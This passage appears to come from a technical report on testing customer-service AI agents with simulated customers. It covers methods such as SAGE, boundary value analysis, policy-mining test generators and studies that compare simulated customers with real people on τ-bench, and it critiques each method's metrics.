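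A tester can avoid much of this by specifying the behaviour and leaving out the group. For example, the tester can write that the customer doesn't know where to find an order number, instead of writing "aged 75" and hoping that the model infers it. This tests whether the agent can help such a customer, but it doesn't show whether older customers get worse service. Testing that requires real older customers, which is why Seshadri and colleagues recruited people of different ages and dialects.

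## Giving simulated customers company knowledge

A persona shapes how a simulated customer talks but contains nothing about what the company sells. A model told only to play an impatient kettle buyer will ask about delivery, returns and price, because those questions suit any shop. If the tester also gives it the product page for a particular kettle, it can ask whether the lid comes off for cleaning or whether the guarantee covers limescale. These questions are harder for the agent because its search software has to find one line in one document.

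The LLM judge also needs company knowledge, because without the text of the guarantee it can't detect that a clear, polite answer about limescale is wrong.

A simulated customer given the text of a company's guarantee may ask about exclusions that real buyers are unlikely to have read. The tester therefore has to decide how much of the company's knowledge to give the simulated customer.

### How SAGE builds a conversation

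*SAGE* (Shea, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that gives company knowledge to both the simulated customer and the judge. Two of the four researchers work at Arklex.ai, which publishes the code. The program works in six steps.

1. The company lists what its agent is supposed to do, and a language model turns each item into a customer's goal. "Provide comparisons of products" might become a wish to compare two robots. SAGE goes through all the goals in turn, so every listed function gets tested.
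2. For each goal, the model picks the relevant kinds of document, such as FAQs or the product catalogue. A clustering program finds the group of passages closest to the goal, and SAGE takes one that it hasn't used before. If it has used them all, it takes one at random.
3. The model builds a customer to whom that passage would matter. Some attributes have fixed options, and the model makes up others, such as industry and budget, to suit the passage. It checks the attributes in pairs (a returning customer can't also be a new sales lead) and writes them up as a short description.
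4. A template combines the goal, the passage and the description into instructions for the simulated customer. The instructions also say to write one short line at a time, hold back details until they are needed, make occasional typing errors and never invent an order number. The customer then talks to the agent until it produces a stop marker or reaches the turn limit.
5. An LLM judge scores each of the agent's replies from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, coherence, verbosity, relevance and faithfulness to company knowledge, with a reason for each score. SAGE keeps the replies that score below 2.
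6. A language model sorts the reasons into broad categories, then merges duplicates into a list of "bugs", meaning distinct agent errors. One bug on the list is that the agent didn't give a robot's weight capacity when a customer asked for it.

### Ideal customer profiles

The customer description in step 3 includes personality traits and demographics, much like other personas. The rest comes from the ideal customer profile, a marketing tool that describes the type of customer most valuable to a business. Sales teams use these profiles to plan whom to approach and how.

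For a company that sells to other businesses, SAGE's profile covers the customer's industry, company size, budget and authority to make the decision. It also records how far the sale has got, from first contact to payment. For a shop that sells to the public, it covers whether the customer decides rationally or intuitively, whether she looks for discounts, value or quality, how loyal she is, and how easily she spends money.

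These attributes give the customer a reason to ask particular questions, but they suit sales better than support. The kettle shop's ideal customer may pay full price and never contact support, unlike someone whose kettle leaks. Testers of a support agent would do better to base the profiles on people who have contacted support.

A profile can also be internally consistent and still not fit the company. In the example that Shea and colleagues print, the customer coordinates events for a hospitality venue, has a budget of $90,000 to $130,000 for robots, and lives in Karachi. But one bug in the paper is that the agent wrongly claimed the company ships internationally, so this ideal customer apparently couldn't have received the robots. The check in step 3 compares the attributes only with each other, so it wouldn't detect a conflict with the shipping policy.

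### What the extra knowledge uncovered

Shea and colleagues tested SAGE on two agents. One answers real customers' questions for a robotics company, using the company's documents. The other is a Shopify shopping agent with 13 tools for tasks such as recommending products and cancelling orders.

To see what ideal customer profiles and company knowledge each contributed, the researchers removed one at a time. The version without profiles kept the customers' personalities, demographics and company knowledge, while the version without company knowledge kept the profiles and a general overview of the company. Each version held 150 conversations with each agent, and the researchers compared these with 150 real conversations with the robotics agent. When GPT-4.1 simulated the customer, the average numbers of unique bugs were as follows.

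| Customers | Robotics agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAGE | 38.6 | 18.0 |
| Without ideal customer profiles | 29.0 | 14.4 |
| Without company knowledge | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Real customers | 14.0 | Not tested |

Company knowledge nearly tripled the number of bugs found in the robotics agent, but raised it by only 38% in the shopping agent. Facts from documents may matter less when much of an agent's work is handling orders. These figures are based on averages over five runs of the bug-finding steps on the same conversations, so they don't show how much the counts would vary with 150 new conversations.

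Company knowledge also helped when other models played the customer. With GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two open models, all now old, it increased the number of bugs found in the robotics agent by 59% to 110%. The gain from profiles was smaller and less consistent. When GPT-5 played the customer, SAGE found 28.8 bugs in the robotics agent with profiles and 27.4 without them. Shea and colleagues state in their summary that SAGE finds 25–33% more bugs than existing methods, which is the gain from profiles with GPT-4.1. Across all five models and both agents, that gain ranged from 5% to 33%.

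One conversation shows how a customer profile and company knowledge can both help expose agent errors. A customer from a farming business wants to compare a delivery robot with others and asks whether it would suit outdoor work. The agent says the robot is built for robust outdoor use, but it is meant mainly for indoor use. The customer then asks how long the robot takes to charge. The agent says about 3 hours, but it actually takes 5.5. Shea and colleagues trace the first question to the customer's profile and the second to company knowledge. A judge without the catalogue would have had no reason to doubt the 3-hour figure.

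In the matching conversation without a profile, the customer asked about the robot's general benefits and exposed no errors. Customers without company knowledge did get bad replies, but these were often repeated. Of the robotics agent's replies to these customers, 8.5% scored below 2 for helpfulness, compared with 6.4% of its replies to full SAGE's customers. Faithfulness was the only one of the five scores for which this agent gave more low-scoring replies with full SAGE (8.6% against 6.1%), as one would expect if specific questions lead the agent to state wrong facts.

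### What a bug count measures

The number of bugs depends on how the program separates them. Under SAGE's instructions, each missing piece of information counts as a separate bug. If the agent fails to give a robot's weight limit, charging time and cleaning speed, that counts as three bugs. If a customer asks "Can you tell me more?" three times and gets three vague answers, that may count as only one. The rule therefore tends to produce higher bug counts for customers who ask specific questions. It is still useful to a developer, who can look up each missing fact, but the three bugs in the robot example may have one cause, such as search software that can't read the specification tables.

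The verbosity score is also a strange way to look for errors, because SAGE's scale runs from 0 for succinct to 4 for wordy, and the cut-off of 2 therefore picks out short replies. In full SAGE's conversations with the shopping agent, 15.9% of replies scored below 2 on verbosity, more than on any other measure. This may have mattered little, because human experts found bugs in nearly all the low-scoring replies they checked. But a company that wants concise answers should reverse the scale or leave it out.

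A count also gives every bug the same weight, regardless of how many customers it affects or how much harm it does. Suppose the kettle shop's agent tells 200 customers a month the wrong returns window, which costs the shop £20 per customer. It also has 30 bugs about obscure accessories, each of which affects one customer a month and costs £5. The returns bug costs the shop £4,000 a month and the accessory bugs cost £150 in total, but a tester who counted bugs would report one returns bug and 30 accessory bugs. To rank them properly, the tester needs an estimate of how often real customers ask each question.

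This makes the comparison with real customers hard to interpret. Shea and colleagues suggest that simulation may find errors more effectively than real conversations, because SAGE found 38.6 bugs and the real conversations contained 14.0. But SAGE works through every goal and prefers passages it hasn't used, while real customers may repeatedly ask the same few questions. One would therefore expect their conversations to contain fewer bugs even if the agent were wrong just as often.

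The real conversations were also a selected group. From a year of logs, the researchers kept only those in English with 3 to 15 turns. They chose this range because more than 20% of the customers in it left their contact details, which the company wants the agent to collect. They say that shorter conversations were typically just greetings and that longer ones often went off topic. But the filter would also remove customers who left after one useless answer or spent 20 turns trying to get a straight reply. These conversations may well contain more errors than the ones that remained.

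Shea and colleagues don't say what company knowledge the judge received for the real conversations, where nobody had assigned the customer a passage. If the judge had less to check against, it would have missed wrong facts. They also don't report how many of the real customers' bugs appeared on SAGE's list. If SAGE had found nearly all of them, it would seem to find what real customers find and more. If it had found few, the two methods would be finding different problems, and the company would need both.

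### Errors the judge misses

Before relying on the judge, Shea and colleagues had human experts check some of its scores. The experts found a bug in 47 of 50 low-scoring replies, and 4 of 50 high-scoring replies contained an error that the judge had missed.

The judge looks excellent on these figures, but high-scoring replies are much more common than low-scoring ones. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 replies and 100 of them score low. The judge has found about 94 replies with errors. Of the other 900, 8% also contain errors, which makes 72 that it missed. Its detection rate is

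$$\frac{94}{94 + 72} \approx 57\%$$

although 94% of its flags are right. The estimate is rough because it rests on only four missed errors. The true share of errors among high-scoring replies could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%, so the judge may have missed as few as 20 or as many as 170.

The list of bugs may be more complete than the 57% suggests, because the judge may catch an error in one reply that it missed in another. But SAGE's judge reads the conversation and the company knowledge, and apparently no record of tool calls, so it would miss the chatbot's false claims that an action succeeded, however many replies contained them.

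The program's final list also contains errors. Three experts wrote their own bug lists for 50 low-scoring replies, and Shea and colleagues compared these with the program's. About 73% of the program's bugs matched the experts', and the program found about 74% of the bugs the experts listed. Because the numbers of false and missed bugs are similar, the total may be about right even though about a quarter of the entries are wrong. A developer should therefore read the linked reply before trying to fix a bug.

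### Customers who know too much

Shea and colleagues give the simulated customer company knowledge partly because real customers will probably have read some of the company's web pages. But SAGE can also draw on material that customers don't normally see, such as inventory tables. It puts the chosen passage into the simulated customer's instructions, so the simulated customer may know the answer before asking the question.

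In one of the paper's examples, a simulated customer asks whether the robotics company ships abroad. The agent wrongly says yes. The customer replies, "Wait, are you sure? I thought it was different." The agent then apologises and gives the right answer. The simulated customer had probably been given the shipping policy. A real customer without it would have had no reason to object, and might have planned a purchase the company couldn't deliver.

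Giving simulated customers the company's documents can also make the agent's job too easy. If the returns page says "change-of-mind returns" and the simulated customer uses the same phrase, the agent's search software will find the page at once. A real customer might write "don't like it, can I send it back", and an agent that fails on that wording could still pass the test.

In *Evaluating Compound AI Systems through Behaviors, Not Benchmarks*, Bhagat, Shastry and colleagues (2025) point out that questions written from documents often follow the structure of the documents rather than the way people use the system. They instead describe a situation first and then find documents for it. For example, a customer might ask an airline's agent for flight times between two cities in different time zones. The test question is just what time a flight from San Francisco to London lands, and the agent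 has to infer that it should answer in London time.

A language model wrote 300 of these situations for each system, and a program chose 30 that differed from each other and covered many documents. Usually only 10 to 15 had suitable documents. The systems failed about twice as often on the resulting questions as on questions from existing datasets written by people. The new questions were therefore harder, but not necessarily more realistic. One asks about the early life of "the historian who chaired history dept at Spelman College", which sounds more like a quiz question than a request for help.

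Human ratings of SAGE don't settle the matter either. Two graduate students rated 40 conversations of each type for how human the customer sounded, on a scale from 1 to 3. Real customers averaged 2.90, full SAGE 2.58, SAGE without profiles 2.38 and SAGE without company knowledge 2.20. Company knowledge seems to have made the customers sound more human, while the difference that profiles made could easily be due to chance. But the raters were judging the customers' language, and a customer can sound natural while asking something that no real customer would want to know.

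A tester can reduce the problem by giving the simulated customer the topic and showing the answer only to the judge. The customer's instructions would say that she wants to know how long the robot takes to charge, and only the judge would see the figure of 5.5 hours. She can also have the documents that a real customer would have, such as an order confirmation. NatWest's digital twins are somewhat similar because Iglesias and colleagues base them on customers' own transactions and past conversations.

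Tests benefit from simulated customers who don't know everything about a product. Shea and colleagues criticise a customer without company knowledge for asking whether a restaurant robot would suit farm work. But their own farming customer exposed an error by asking about outdoor work for a robot meant for indoor use. A customer who knew the whole product page might never have asked that question.

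### Turning written rules into test cases

SAGE chooses a passage but leaves the details of the request to the language model. From the kettle shop's returns page, the model may create one customer who received her kettle 12 days ago and another who received hers 80 days ago. But the agent is most likely to get the rule wrong near day 30, when refunds end. If the model chose a day between 0 and 90 at random, there would be an 80% chance that none of ten conversations about returns involved day 30 or 31.

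Weller, Cai and Zhou (2026), in *Generating Synthetic Multi-Turn Conversations For Scalable Functional Testing Of Conversational AI Systems*, choose the details more systematically. They generate conversations, with language models playing the parts, to test a system that decides insurance claims. Their method combines personas with equivalence partitioning and boundary value analysis, two standard software-testing techniques. Their results are preliminary, but both techniques are old and well understood.

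ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the syllabus for a widely used software-testing certificate, defines both. Equivalence partitioning divides inputs into groups whose members the software should treat alike. The kettle shop's rule creates three groups: up to day 30 (refund), days 31 to 60 (store credit), and day 61 onwards (neither). In theory, one test per group is enough, because a fault that affects one member should affect them all.

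Boundary value analysis adds tests at the edges of the groups, where programmers most often make mistakes. The simpler version tests the last value of one group and the first value of the next, here days 30 and 31. A stricter version also tests day 30's other neighbour, day 29. The table shows what three faulty agents would offer, with the wrong answers in bold.

| Days since delivery | Correct answer | Agent reads "within 30 days" as "under 30 days" | Agent thinks the window is 45 days | Agent gives refunds only on day 30 exactly |
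|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | Refund | Refund | Refund | **Credit** |
| 30 | Refund | **Credit** | Refund | Refund |
| 31 | Credit | Credit | **Refund** | Credit |

Each day catches a fault that the other two miss. The code behind a refund tool could easily contain the last fault, even though it looks odd. ISTQB gives a similar example, in which a programmer writes "equals 10" instead of "at most 10". A thorough tester would also test day 32, since day 31 is itself the edge of a group, and would do the same around day 60.

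For these tests, the tester changes only the delivery date in the order record and keeps the customer and her request the same. The customer can say that the kettle came "about a month ago", so that the agent has to look up the date. The tester must first settle what the rule means. If the company hasn't decided whether the day of delivery counts as day 0 or day 1, nobody can say whether the agent is right on day 30.

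The technique works only for values that come in order, such as days or amounts of money. Reasons for returning a kettle, such as "wrong colour" or "leaks", have no order and therefore no edges, so the tester can use only the groups. Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis white paper*, says that testers often misunderstand how to apply the technique.

With ordinary software, one test per group may be enough, but a language model's answer may also depend on the customer's persona or change from run to run. If the shop's agent wrongly offers a refund on day 31 in one run out of five, a single test will miss the fault 80% of the time, while ten runs will miss it only 11% of the time. Testing three days with three personas, with ten runs of each combination, already takes 90 conversations for one edge of one rule.

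Customers may also leave out the value that the rule depends on. *TAI3* (2025) sorts the values for each detail of a tool call into valid, invalid and underspecified (missing or vague). For the kettle shop's order lookup, a valid value is a real order number and an invalid one is a number that doesn't exist. "The one I bought for my sister" is underspecified, and the agent should ask for more information instead of guessing.

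Rules with several conditions need even more tests. If a refund depends on the date, whether the customer has used the kettle and whether it is faulty, there are eight combinations of yes and no. Ten yes-or-no conditions would give 1,024. Testers often list the combinations in a table and cross out those that can't occur or don't affect the answer. For example, if the shop always refunds faulty kettles, the other two conditions matter only for kettles that aren't faulty.

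### Finding the rules from outside

Some edge cases depend on the stage of the conversation instead of a number. The kettle shop's agent should issue store credit only after the customer has accepted it, so a "yes" counts only if the agent has already made the offer. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentEval, a program that tests steps like this one without seeing the company's documents. It talks to the agent, maps the stages that the conversations pass through, and writes tests for each stage. For an airline's agent, one test might have the customer confirm a cancellation before the agent has asked for confirmation. On four agents, the tests covered an average of 39 to 46 distinct rules each and wrongly flagged 3% to 7% of the correct behaviour they checked.

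A later program from the same group, *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), does more to find both what a rule allows and what it forbids. It collects policy statements from the agent's own replies, for example that all flights in a booking must have the same cabin class. A language model writes a test for each statement, then varies it using a list of 91 changes, such as leaving out a required detail. The program learns which changes tend to produce usable tests and tries those more often.

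To see whether such tests would catch a new fault, the researchers made eight copies each of an airline agent and a retail agent and rewrote one policy passage in each copy. *AdaT²*'s tests caught all eight faults in the airline agent and four of the eight in the retail agent. AgentEval's tests caught five airline faults and two retail faults, though there were fewer than a third as many of them. Neither set caught the other four retail faults, including one in the rule for handing a customer over to a human representative.

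Even *AdaT²* covered both sides of fewer than a quarter of the rules it tested. Showing that an agent applies a 30-day refund limit takes tests on both day 30 and day 31, because an agent that granted every refund would pass the first and one that refused every refund would pass the second.

Taking the rules from the agent's replies also assumes that the agent is usually right. If Air Canada's chatbot gave everyone the same wrong answer about bereavement fares, *AdaT²* would record it as the policy, and the chatbot would pass. These tests are good at detecting changes in an agent's behaviour, but the tester needs the company's written rules to check whether the original behaviour was right. IntellAgent (Levi and Kadar, 2025) arranges those rules in a graph and generates simulated conversations from it.

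## How simulated customers differ from real ones

A simulated customer can sound exactly like a person and still be a poor test of a chatbot. Suppose a customer contacts a shop about a kettle, and the agent opens the wrong order and offers her store credit for a toaster. A real customer would probably object that she never bought a toaster. A simulated one might accept the credit and thank the agent in a lower-case message with a typing error. "Realistic" can therefore mean several things, including writing like a customer and reacting to errors like one, and a model may do the first without the second.

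| Claim | What a real customer might do | What a tester could miss if the simulated one doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | Write "kettle refund 41 days" | The agent misreads fragments |
| Similar disclosure | Give her order number only when asked | The agent guesses instead of asking |
| Similar reactions to mistakes | Say that she never bought a toaster | The agent can't recover from its own error |
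| Similar ratings | Call the service poor | Nothing, if a separate checker looks for errors |

Differences in what customers disclose and how they react probably matter most for finding errors, because they change what the agent has to do. Differences in wording matter when the agent misunderstands the customer, and differences in ratings matter only if a company uses simulated customers to judge the agent.

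A small experiment in *ECom-Bench* (2025), a test of support agents for online shops, fits this ranking. On 20 tasks sensitive to the customer's persona, a GPT-4o agent succeeded 58.3% of the time with a calm, patient and clear customer. Anger alone lowered that to 55.0%, impatience to 48.1% and vagueness to 45.0%. Twenty tasks are too few to show whether vagueness lowers success more than impatience does. NatWest's chatbot also had more trouble with confused customers than with angry ones.

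### The same tasks with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant read a task's instruction, played the customer in a chat window and filled in a survey about the agent. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers also had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout, so differences in its results should come from the customers.

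To summarise how closely each model resembled people, the team devised the User-Sim Index, which averages six scores out of 100:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}$$

The four $D$ scores cover communication style, disclosure of information, clarification (questions, doubt and pushback) and reactions to errors. ECE is the calibration error, adapted from Seshadri and colleagues. The tasks are split into five groups by difficulty, and ECE is the average of the gaps in each group between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people, weighted by group size. Eval measures how closely a model's survey answers match those of the people who had the conversations.

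Each $D$ score is itself an average of Dice scores, one for each habit that a program can count. If a habit has the rate $M$ among a model's messages and $H$ among people's, then

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's score for short messages is therefore

$$\frac{2 \times 1.0}{1.0 + 29.0} \times 100 \approx 6.7$$

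The model did better on politeness, scoring about 48. It used words such as "please" in 49.0% of its messages, while people used them in 15.3% of theirs. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so 1% against 2% scores the same as 30% against 60%. The formula also compares averages, so a model could get a perfect score by behaving identically in every conversation, however much real customers vary.

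The table shows results for people and three of the models. The scores for people measure how closely the three groups of participants matched each other, so they are a reasonable ceiling.

| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| Disclosure | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 |
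| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 |
| Calibration, 100(1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** | **60.3** |

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 76.0 on the index, the highest of the 31 models. About two thirds of the gap between its score and people's comes from communication style and ratings, which matter least for finding errors. Its score for reactions to errors was within six points of people's, though that component of the index is the least reliable, as explained below.

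The index also doesn't reliably show which model best estimates the success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error (0.081, the same as the error between groups of people), but its index was among the worst. GPT-5.1 had an index of 73.5 and a calibration error of 0.172. A company that only wanted to know how often this agent would succeed with these people should have chosen Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though it wrote much less like them.

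All 31 models are now old, but newer models won't necessarily simulate customers better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Scores rose reliably with general ability only among OpenAI's models.

### Customers who make it easy

Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers as an "easy mode" for the agent. In one retail task, for example, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and ZIP code, plus the order number if the customer has it. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent failed to find the account and asked again, and the conversation took eight customer messages. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same name and ZIP code in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The agent found the order at once, and the conversation took three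 customer messages. The difference in wording may have caused the agent's failure, but a single pair of conversations can't show that.

In an airline task, the customer wanted to change a trip from New York to Chicago, and the agent brought up the wrong booking. The human customer wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. When GPT-4o played the customer, the agent said the booking it had been given was for a different route. GPT-4o apologised, said it wasn't sure which booking was right, and asked the agent to add three bags to this one anyway. If a simulated customer goes along with a change to the wrong booking, the test doesn't show whether the agent can correct the mistake.

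Not every model erred in the same direction. GPT-4o expressed doubt in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%. UserLM-8B, a small model trained specifically to imitate users, did so in only 3.0%. It also used phrases of certainty such as "definitely" about ten times as often as people, and gave nearly twice as many order numbers, email addresses and similar details per message. In some conversations it switched roles and introduced itself as a customer service agent.

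The agent passed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers and more, up to 77.8%, with customers simulated by most of the general-purpose models. Its success rate was below 63.6% with the four models trained to imitate users or human style. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the task instructions, which would make the simulated customer's errors look like the agent's.

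The same doubt applies to the human participants. If one overlooked half of a long instruction, the records would end up wrong and τ-bench would fail the agent. Real customers are careless too, but they have no hidden instruction specifying what they should want, so some of the 14-point gap may come from careless role-playing.

### What the customer thinks happened

Participants' judgments of whether the agent had completed their task bore little relation to τ-bench's official result. They judged 70.6% of the officially failed conversations successful, and 33% of the officially passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. If Zhou and colleagues counted partial successes the same way in both groups, participants were about as likely to report success after an official failure as after an official pass.

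This doesn't mean that τ-bench was wrong about 70.6% of the failures. An agent can solve a problem in a way that the benchmark's author didn't foresee, and some of the benchmark's tasks have faulty answers. But some participants may also have believed false claims of success like those Advani counted. (The chat window did display some of the agent's tool calls, which a real customer wouldn't see, but few participants are likely to have audited them.)

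The passed conversations that people called unsuccessful are less concerning, because correct refusals can explain them. Survey participants could answer that a policy prevented the agent from completing the task and that the agent had clearly explained the policy. Of the conversations with that answer, 81% had passed, as they should if the refusal was correct. τ-bench gives a correct refusal the same score as a completed task, but customers experience them very differently.

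People's ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were also almost the same for passed and failed conversations. A company therefore has to check for wrong records and bad service separately.

Language models were also a poor substitute for the participants' opinions. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 complete the same survey about the same conversations. It rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by an average of 1.11 points on a three-point scale, which is more than half the scale's range. It also overestimated people's willingness to use the agent again, but it rated task completion slightly lower than they did.

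### Role-players and word lists

The participants were acting, with no real holiday or refund at stake, so real customers may be angrier, quicker to leave or more determined. Most participants spoke English as their first language, and all of them talked to the same agent. Zhou and colleagues also tested five of the simulated customers with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent. The order of those five on the index barely changed, but no people talked to that agent.

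The team also removed conversations in which a GPT-5 judge rated the participant's role-playing as poor. The judge was instructed to check, among other things, whether participants had made a reasonable effort and had avoided inventing facts such as a user ID. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 9 of the 11 that a researcher had failed and 6 of the 40 that the researcher had passed. The filter was probably necessary, but it may have removed some participants who resembled the many real customers who make little effort and misremember their details.

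The score for reactions to errors has a more serious problem. A program searches all of the customer's messages for words that suggest emotion, accusation or a change of plan, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. One of its markers for a change of plan is "instead". In another task, a participant asked for the same luggage set "just in red instead", which would apparently count as a change of strategy even though the task required it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't measure responses to particular errors, and that they don't know how often it is right. DeepSeek-V3.1's score of 87.6 is therefore weak evidence of whether it would object to an agent's mistake.

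Other evidence suggests that models fall short in simulating how people react to an agent. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compared 2,000 simulated conversations with studies of human participants, in situations where the agent's aims partly conflicted with the user's. The simulations reproduced the effects of personality fairly well, but may not have captured how sensitive people are to the agent's observable traits.

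### Asking for a more human customer

The easiest fix is to tell the model what it does wrong. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks. They gave it new instructions to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back, and show frustration when the agent made a mistake.

| Measure | People | Usual instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
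| Words in the first two messages, as a share of all | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages expressing doubt | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Reactions to errors (score) | – | 73.6 | 50.1 |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| **User-Sim Index** | – | **70.9** | **64.6** |

The model became less polite and less hasty, but it expressed too much doubt and showed less emotion, even though it had been asked to express frustration. The index fell by 6.3 points, and reactions and calibration accounted for nearly all of the drop.

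The fall in the reactions score may mean little. If each customer wrote about eight messages, 50 conversations would contain 400, and the number showing emotion would have fallen from about five to about three. The rise in calibration error is more worrying, since it means the agent's success rate with simulated customers moved further from its rate with people. But that rise could easily be due to chance too, because the 50 tasks were spread over five difficulty groups. Zhou and colleagues themselves call the experiment small and initial.

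Instructions about mood can also affect models very differently. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that when τ-bench told a simulated customer "You are extremely distraught", GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset, while Llama 3 70B added stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears. GPT-5 mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with τ-bench's mood instructions and 514 without them. Zhu and colleagues call this directive amplification.

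The customer's mood instructions also affect the agent's score. When the researchers removed them from the retail tasks but kept the customer's goals, a GPT-4.1 agent's average success rate rose from 61.4% to 68.4%. The increase ranged from under 2 percentage points with GPT-5 mini as the customer to almost 17 with GPT-4o. Two companies could therefore test the same agent on the same tasks and report quite different results because they used different models to play the customer.

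### Borrowing the habits of real people

RealUserSim replaces invented moods with habits taken from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. For each of 7,275 users, GPT-4o wrote up to 15 commands, such as to leave out the full stop in one-line replies, with examples from that user's messages. The examples show the model simulating the user how strongly to express each habit, which a word like "informal" can't do.

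To test the profiles, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate the users in 600 conversations, after removing any examples that came from the conversation being imitated. A GPT-4o judge compared each imitation with the original on five points and decided whether they matched. The match rate rose from 24.2% without a profile to 45.3% with one.

Technical knowledge matched 93% of the time either way, which inflates the starting figure. On the other four points (personality, writing style, sharing of information and pacing), the average match rate rose from about 7% to 33%, a large improvement, but two thirds of the comparisons still failed. Writing style matched least often, at 26%, because GPT-4o had trouble writing messily even when told to. A 100% match rate isn't realistic, since one person's own conversations wouldn't always match each other either.

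Zhu and colleagues then gave randomly chosen profiles to the customers in τ-bench. Averaged over six models playing the customer, the agent's success rate was 3.2 points lower on the airline tasks and 3.5 points lower on the retail tasks than with customers who had neither a profile nor a mood. They interpret this as a realistic stress test. But the effect ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3, and with six models and results this scattered, the average effect could be zero.

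The largest fall came from gpt-oss-20b on the retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues say this model ignores its system instructions, which contained the profile. If so, the profile can't have caused the fall. Without that model, the average retail fall is only about 1 point, although the airline fall grows to about 5.

The examples of failures also mix errors by the agent with errors by the simulated customer. In one, the customer typed "GIMME A REFUND PLS" when the task called for compensation, and the agent took it as a request to cancel. In another, a terse customer asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed" without saying which two, and the agent cancelled four. This failure is still informative because the agent should have asked which ones, even though the customer had left out a detail in its instructions. A third failure was entirely the simulated customer's fault, because it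 was supposed to demand a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but it agreed to cancel at the first attempt.

The profiles may also be a poor fit for customer service. WildChat's users are mostly young, and many were asking a chatbot for help with homework or writing. People may write differently to a company they have paid.

### Evolving the personas

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes Persona Policies, a method that searches for instructions that make a model behave more like the people in existing conversations, so it doesn't rely on anyone's idea of a realistic customer. For the customer-service tasks, it uses 495 conversations collected by Zhou and colleagues. The search repeats four steps.

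1. A short program asks a language model to invent several customers for a task and to write each one a set of instructions about how to talk.
2. Another model follows those instructions in conversations with an agent.
3. The method scores the conversations on 19 habits, such as message length and doubt. A classifier trained on real and simulated conversations estimates how human each one looks. A second score rewards the group of customers for covering the range of real behaviour, so that the search can't settle on one convincing type.
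4. A language model reads the scores and some of the best and worst conversations, and rewrites the program.

After up to 70 rounds, the researchers chose the program that did best on a set of validation tasks and tested it on other tasks. The first programs used vague traits such as "terse". The evolved programs contained more practical instructions, such as to answer only one of the agent's questions at a time or to leave the order number out of the first message.

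The table gives the average of the four $D$ scores on airline and retail tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the customer.

| Customers | Average of $D_1$ to $D_4$ |
|---|---|
| Default simulated customer | 57.1 |
| Personas written in one request | 48.9 |
| Program before evolution | 51.2 |
| Program after evolution | 74.5 |
| People | 93.4 |

These figures help explain why Zhou and colleagues' persona prompt failed. Here too, personas written without feedback made the simulated customers less like real people. A model told to be hesitant overshoots because it has no measure of how hesitant people are. The search had feedback, so it could detect the overshoot and try again.

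The methods also had different targets. Persona Policies tuned its customers on the habits that make up the $D$ scores, so they should do well on those scores. The average leaves out calibration, which got much worse under Zhou and colleagues' prompt. RealUserSim aimed to imitate the style of one particular person, and doing that well needn't bring a group's averages closer to those of shoppers.

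A blind test supports Persona Policies independently of its own scoring. Sixteen people read 87 retail conversations and judged whether the customer was human. They judged 80.4% of the evolved customers to be human, compared with 80.0% of the real people and 46.5% of the default simulated customers. So readers could not distinguish the evolved customers from real ones, at least when reading a finished transcript.

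The researchers also trained two copies of an agent, one on conversations with default customers and one on a mixture that included evolved customers. Thirty-six people then held 239 conversations with the agents without knowing which one they had. The agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of its tasks, and the other completed 29.5%. The 23% improvement given in the paper's summary is relative. The difference is 7 percentage points, and chance could produce a gap that size in 239 conversations. Comparing the agents within tasks gives a stronger result, with about double the odds of success for the agent trained on the mixture. Participants also reported unwanted actions in 10.2% of conversations with that agent, compared with 18.6% for the other.

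The human test may have favoured this agent, though. To stop participants from reciting their instructions, the chat window revealed facts piece by piece and suggested two directions for the next message. One suggestion was always cooperative, and the other had the customer doubt, withhold information or push back. Participants wrote their own words and could ignore the suggestions. But the suggestions encouraged them to behave somewhat like the evolved customers, so the test may overstate how much the training would help with customers who get no such prompts.

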